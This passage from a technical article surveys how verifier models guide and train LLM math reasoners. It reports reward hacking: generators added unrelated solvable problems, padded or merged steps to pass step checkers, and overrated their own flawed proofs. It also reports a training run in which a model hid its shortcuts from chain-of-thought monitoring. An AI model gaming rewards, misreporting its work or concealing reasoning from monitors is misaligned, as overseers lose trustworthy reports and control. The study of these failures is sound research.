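*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains why choosing the highest score makes this worse. Suppose one candidate step can still lead to the right answer, and its true score exceeds that of any bad candidate by two standard deviations of the checker's noise. It outscores a single bad candidate 92% of the time, but it outscores seven bad candidates only 71% of the time, because any of the seven might get a lucky score. The system would make ten such choices in a row correctly only 3% of the time.

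Writing more versions of each step makes a good version more likely to appear, but it also gives bad versions more chances to be chosen. Joo and Klabjan reduce this risk by keeping a set of partial reasoning chains that both score well and differ from each other. If the checker overrates one kind of argument, the set will probably still include others. Their method improved step-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives, including some that checked only finished answers, in 14 of 16 settings.

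Beam search also did better in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), which gave each method the same number of generations per problem and treated calls to the checker as the main resource to conserve. On 500 MATH problems, beam search clearly beat choosing among whole solutions at small and moderate budgets, but it stopped improving at larger ones. Selective checking worked best. Filtering the candidates first and checking fewer of them gave 55.2% accuracy with 44.8 calls per problem, compared with 45.0% accuracy and 64 calls when every candidate was checked.

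The result of a comparison can depend on whether it counts the compute used by the checker. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), an answer checker's compute grows with the number of answers, while a step checker's grows with the number of steps multiplied by the candidates per step. Judging eight finished answers takes eight calls, while judging eight candidates at each of ten steps takes 80. Token counts like those in the table above don't include this compute.

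### Dropping weak chains early

A system can also use an early check only to decide which chains to finish. Bi and colleagues' method cuts 64 chains to eight after 2,048 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the chains' average accuracy rose from 30.1% to 37.9%, and they report that token use fell by more than 73%.

This is safer than choosing a winner at every step because the system makes fewer decisions and keeps several chains. If 19 of the 64 chains would end on the right answer, eight chains picked at random would include at least one of them 95% of the time, so the score only needs to be somewhat better than chance to be useful. On a problem where only one or two chains would succeed, a bad early score could easily remove them all.

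Some systems reject candidates even earlier. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a step checker to score partly written steps, so that it can drop poor candidates after a few tokens. This approach can't catch the wrong subtraction in the bakery chain until the generator writes 65, because "144 − 89 =" contains no error.

Generating fewer tokens doesn't always produce an answer sooner. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes methods that generate fewer reasoning chains from methods that cut individual chains short. In its experiments, methods that chose the number of chains during generation could add substantial delay because they kept the hardware from processing chains in parallel.

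### Withholding answers instead of correcting them

Checks can make a system look more accurate without producing more correct answers. In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported on a benchmark of six reliability layers, which are checks that developers add on top of a model. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover lost accuracy.

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records from documents and gets 800 right. A set of checks withholds 150 wrong records and 50 right ones. The accuracy of the released records rises from 80% to 94%, but the number of right records released falls from 800 to 750. Someone still has to deal with the 200 withheld records.

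InfoQ recommends tracking yield, meaning how much usable output the system delivers, as well as accuracy. It also found that deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, beat paid models, and that the quality of the initial extraction limited the whole system's yield. Withholding a flagged answer can be the right choice in medicine or law, where a wrong answer may do more harm than a missing one. But a developer who wants more right answers needs a system that can repair flagged errors, or a better generator.

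### Which tasks suit each timing

Early checking makes most sense when a mistake is hard to undo, such as issuing a wrong refund, because an agent can propose several actions and carry out only the best one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested this on two sets of agent tasks. With nine proposed actions per step instead of one, the success rate rose by 7 points on TauBench, to 55.7%, and by 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, to 54.3%. The same checker raised accuracy on AIME from 71.5% to 90.0% when used on finished answers. These results show that one checker can be used at both stages, but not which stage is better, because the tests used different tasks.

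Early checking is also better when the check is reliable and takes little compute. Suppose half of all chains contain an error, which falls halfway through on average, and the checker catches 80% of errors without false alarms. Stopping at each caught error saves 20% of the text. If checking a step takes more than a quarter as much compute as writing it, the checks use more compute than they save. The real-time equation checker, which runs on an ordinary processor in about 25 milliseconds, is well below that limit. So are simple rule programs like those in *interwhen*, at least when they can read an agent's actions directly. A large model that writes a paragraph about every line is well above it, so it is worth using only if it leads to better answers.

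For most questions with a short final answer, checking at the end is the better default. The generator can correct its own mistakes first, and the checker can read the whole chain. This applies especially outside mathematics, where step labels are poor, and to models that often abandon one approach and try another. When a system already writes dozens of chains, dropping the weakest once partway through and comparing the rest at the end will often take less compute than finishing them all.

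Long tasks are the hardest case. If a generator rarely completes a chain correctly, a check at the end will often have no correct chain to choose, so the system has to catch errors along the way. But a long chain also gives an unreliable step checker more chances to do harm. Early checking is therefore most promising for long tasks with dependable intermediate tests, such as running a program after each change or submitting each lemma of a proof to Lean. Where no such test exists, the system should at least be able to return to an earlier step, because its checker will sometimes approve a wrong step.

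## What happens when models are trained against a checker

When developers reward a generator for passing a checker, each error the checker misses makes similar errors more likely. The generator learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, which includes both right answers and wrong answers it mistakes for right ones. If the checker is only used after training, a missed error lets one wrong answer through but doesn't change the generator.

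DeepSeek's training method, which compares 16 attempts at each problem, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong. With an answer key, they all get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing. If a checker model decides the reward instead, one wrong attempt might pass because it states a false claim confidently. The mean reward is then 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so that attempt gets a normalized reward of 3.87, compared with only 1.73 for each correct chain in the earlier bakery example. The same trick may work on other problems, so training can reinforce it repeatedly.

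Cobbe and colleagues noted that choosing the highest-scoring of many finished solutions also favors those that fool the checker. But the generator doesn't learn from that choice unless developers later train it on the chosen solutions.

DeepSeek avoided checker models for this reason when it trained R1-Zero, but later projects, including one of DeepSeek's own, have used them with good results.

### Rewarding proofs

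In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs. Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team then trained a checker to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. The checker received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the experts' score.

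Under this reward, a checker could correctly give a flawed proof 0, justify the score with an error that didn't exist, and still get the full reward. The team therefore trained a second model to judge whether the errors the checker reported were real and justified its score, and multiplied the checker's reward by that judgement. The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model was used both to set the reward and to rate quality, so some of the increase may come from analyses that it rated more highly but that were no better.

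The generator also needed a reason to admit its mistakes. When the team asked it to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the checker easily found flaws. During training, it therefore had to write a self-assessment after each proof. The combined reward was

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the checker's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. With $m=1$, the rewards are:

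| Checker's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns something, but fixing it earns much more.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the team retrained the checker in every round. To label new proofs, they ran the checker many times on each one and used the second check to confirm or reject the errors it reported. If the second check confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no errors in any analysis, the proof received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

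The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the model can't have earned the scores by fooling its own checker. But it also used a lot of computation on each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, or 4,096 checks, and continuing for up to 16 rounds of revision. The results don't show how much of the success came from the training and how much from this search.

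### Training without an answer key

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained step checkers without human labels or known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 16 separate checks of each solution, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 written checks.

The resulting checker scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from single checks. It also did slightly better than a checker whose labels came from a model that had seen the right answers (66.4). Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biased the labeling model, which tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in those that didn't.

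The team then rewarded a 7-billion-parameter generator for passing a version of the checker that writes out its reasoning. The generator's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when an answer key supplied the reward. Some of these sets are small, and the lead on each AIME competition is one problem out of 30. But the generator trained with the checker also led on all six sets when the team averaged 16 attempts per problem. Training with a version of the checker that gave verdicts without written reasoning produced 44.1% accuracy, about the same as the answer key.

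The generator's reward in these results was the checker's overall verdict on each solution. Verdicts on single steps affected the reward only indirectly, and using them directly caused the problems described below.

### Feedback without step rewards

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use a step checker's comments to guide the generator but let the answer key decide the reward. The checker learns from the answer key too, since its own reward depends on whether its overall verdict is right. When the generator fails a problem and the checker notices, training continues as follows:

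1. The checker identifies the first error, at step $t$, and explains what is wrong.
2. The system restarts the solution from each of the steps 1 to $t$. At step $t$, the generator sees the explanation and has to fix the error. At earlier steps, it simply continues from the accepted steps, because the real mistake may have come before the visible one.
3. The answer key scores the new attempts, and the generator learns from those that succeed.

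If the checker's comment is misleading and every retry fails, all the rewards are equal, so the generator learns nothing from them. A bad comment wastes computation in this case but doesn't directly reward a bad step.

The table compares STRIDE with training on the answer key alone and with TANGO, an earlier method that turns the checker's verdicts on steps into rewards. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

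| Training method | Average on five mathematics sets | Average on four sets from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 37.0% | 57.6% |
| TANGO | 46.1% | 61.1% |
| STRIDE | 51.1% | 64.9% |

The checkers in TANGO and STRIDE improved at almost the same rate during training, which suggests STRIDE's advantage came from how it used the checker. Adding step rewards to STRIDE lowered its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 84.6% to 82.6%. STRIDE's gains were smaller with a Llama model, whose mathematics average was 32.3% with the answer key alone and 36.0% with STRIDE.

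The written comments account for only part of the improvement. On the same MATH problems, accuracy was 74.6% with the answer key alone and 79.1% when the generator restarted from several steps without any comments. Adding the comments raised it to 84.6%. STRIDE still needs an answer key, and it rewards a retry that reaches the right answer even if the reasoning is bad.

### Ways to game a step reward

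Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Rahman and colleagues saw their generators do this in three ways, depending on how the researchers calculated the reward.

| How the reward worked | What the generator learned to do |
|---|---|
| The checker gave an overall verdict, with no rules about format | Add an unrelated problem that it could solve |
| Part of the reward was the share of steps the checker accepted | Split simple work into many small steps |
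| Each step's reward was divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |

The first trick was the most destructive. In one example, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The correct answer is 204, but the generator answered 2.5 and then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The checker judged the matrix calculation and gave the full reward. Within 50 to 100 rounds of training, both step checkers gave almost every solution the full reward, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

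The second trick is easiest to see with the bakery chain. The reward was

$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y,$$

where the checker accepts $k$ of $n$ steps, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the checker works perfectly. It accepts steps 1 and 5, rejects the other four, and rejects the solution, so the reward is $0.4\times 2/6$, or 0.13. If the generator adds 12 true but useless lines, such as "There are 6 trays" and "A bag holds 5 rolls", the checker accepts 14 of 18 steps and the reward rises to 0.31. The answer is still 128 euros.

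Because the training method rescales rewards within each group, even a difference of 0.18 can have a large effect. If the other 15 attempts are equally wrong and have no padding, the padded chain gets a normalized reward of 3.87, the same as the lone wrong attempt that passed in the earlier example. A more accurate checker wouldn't help, because the checker made no mistakes here.

The same thing happened in the team's experiments. Early in training, the generator solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. Later, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, starting with "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used." Longer solutions were also harder to check. With another reward that used step verdicts, the checker found few errors in very long solutions, which encouraged the generator to make them longer still.

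In the third trick, the model exploited the opposite incentive by writing its solution as a single step. Each step of a correct ten-step solution earns a tenth of a point, but the only step in a solution can earn a whole point. The checker usually approved the first part of such a solution, which was enough to earn the point.

Rules about format stopped the first trick, and penalties on the number of steps can discourage the other two. But developers can write such rules only after they notice a trick. Here, the known answers to the test problems exposed the tricks. On a task without known answers, the rising reward would have looked like progress.

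Majority voting also failed as a direct reward. When the team rewarded answers that matched the majority of 16 attempts, the generator at first improved about as much as it did with an answer key. After about 150 rounds, its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Errors that don't average out

Training can tolerate some random mistakes by a checker because wrong rewards in opposite directions tend to cancel out. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) tested whether the mistakes are random within a group of attempts at the same problem. The study used 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model, with simple programs comparing each answer to an answer key.

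The programs' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. By the formula for the effective number of votes, eight answers therefore carried as much information as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53}\approx 1.7$$

independent ones. Kohli's similar result concerned several judges of one item, while this one concerns a single checker judging several answers. Adding more attempts to the group would therefore help little.

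One likely cause is that answers to the same problem often have the same form. If a program fails to match equal expressions with square roots, it may reject every correct answer in the group. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and about zero for answers with units. The difficulty of the problem may also explain some of the clustering, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes.

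If the program rejects all eight correct answers, the generator learns nothing from the problem. If it accepts one way of writing the answer and rejects another, the generator learns to use the accepted form, which is usually harmless. The same mechanism would be more dangerous if a step checker reliably accepted a certain kind of bad argument. Xin cites earlier experiments in which adding up to 15% random errors to the rewards lowered accuracy by less than two points, while systematic errors could make training stall or collapse. A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train against.

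### Hiding the evidence

Training can also change what the generator writes about its own work. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a model could detect reward hacking in programming tasks much better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The agent often described its plan openly. Penalizing such plans would be a natural next step, and Google has described what happened when it did this by accident.

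Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

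If shortcuts rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, though someone who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related words stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

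This was one small run, and it involved deliberate shortcuts rather than honest mistakes. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But a step checker creates a similar incentive when its verdicts become rewards. A generator can avoid a rejected step by reasoning better or by leaving the step out. In the bakery problem, it could skip the subtraction and write only "That leaves 13 bags for the afternoon", which would keep the error but remove the line where a checker could most easily have found it.

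A step checker that only triggers a rewrite while the generator is in use doesn't create this incentive, because the generator isn't trained on the checker's verdicts. The incentive returns if developers later use the approved chains as training data.

Reasoning can also disappear from the text when nobody trains the model against a checker. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A November OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Step checkers that read the chain of thought may therefore have less reasoning to check as models improve.

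*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as depending on five conditions that must all hold, only one of which is the monitor's ability to catch harm. Similarly, a perfect step checker is of little use if the reasoning it reads isn't the reasoning that produced the answer. Checks on the answer itself, such as running code or testing an equation, don't have this weakness.

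### What developers can do

Developers can train against one checker and keep another for testing. If the generator's pass rate rises from 60% to 90% with the first checker but stays near 60% with the second, the generator has probably learned to exploit the first. Keeping the second checker for testing means developers can't use it to improve the generator, even if it is the better checker. It also has to make different mistakes from the first, because a trick that fools both will go unnoticed. It becomes less independent whenever developers use it to choose between versions of a model. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the highest score, they are also selecting for errors that the checker misses.

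Developers can also reward only outcomes, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This removes the direct incentive to pad, shorten or hide steps. But it works only for tasks whose answers a program can check reliably, and it loses the improvement that Wang and colleagues found when they also required sound reasoning. STRIDE recovers some of the benefit of a step checker, but only for tasks with known answers.

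Rewarding only outcomes may not fully protect the written reasoning either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several threats to it, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the output that earns the reward. The model may therefore apply what it learns about presenting answers to its reasoning as well.

A third option is to keep retraining the checker on the generator's latest work, as Shao and colleagues did. This can close loopholes as they appear, but it takes more computation and a steady supply of reliable labels. It also makes progress harder to measure, because scores from an old checker and a new one aren't directly comparable. Automatic labels make retraining easier but can preserve the checker's blind spots. In DeepSeek's procedure, a proof gets full marks if no confirmed complaint remains after repeated checks. A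 flawed proof that every check accepts would therefore be labeled correct, and the next checker would learn to accept it too. Finding such errors requires evidence from outside this process, such as occasional grading by experts or a formal proof.
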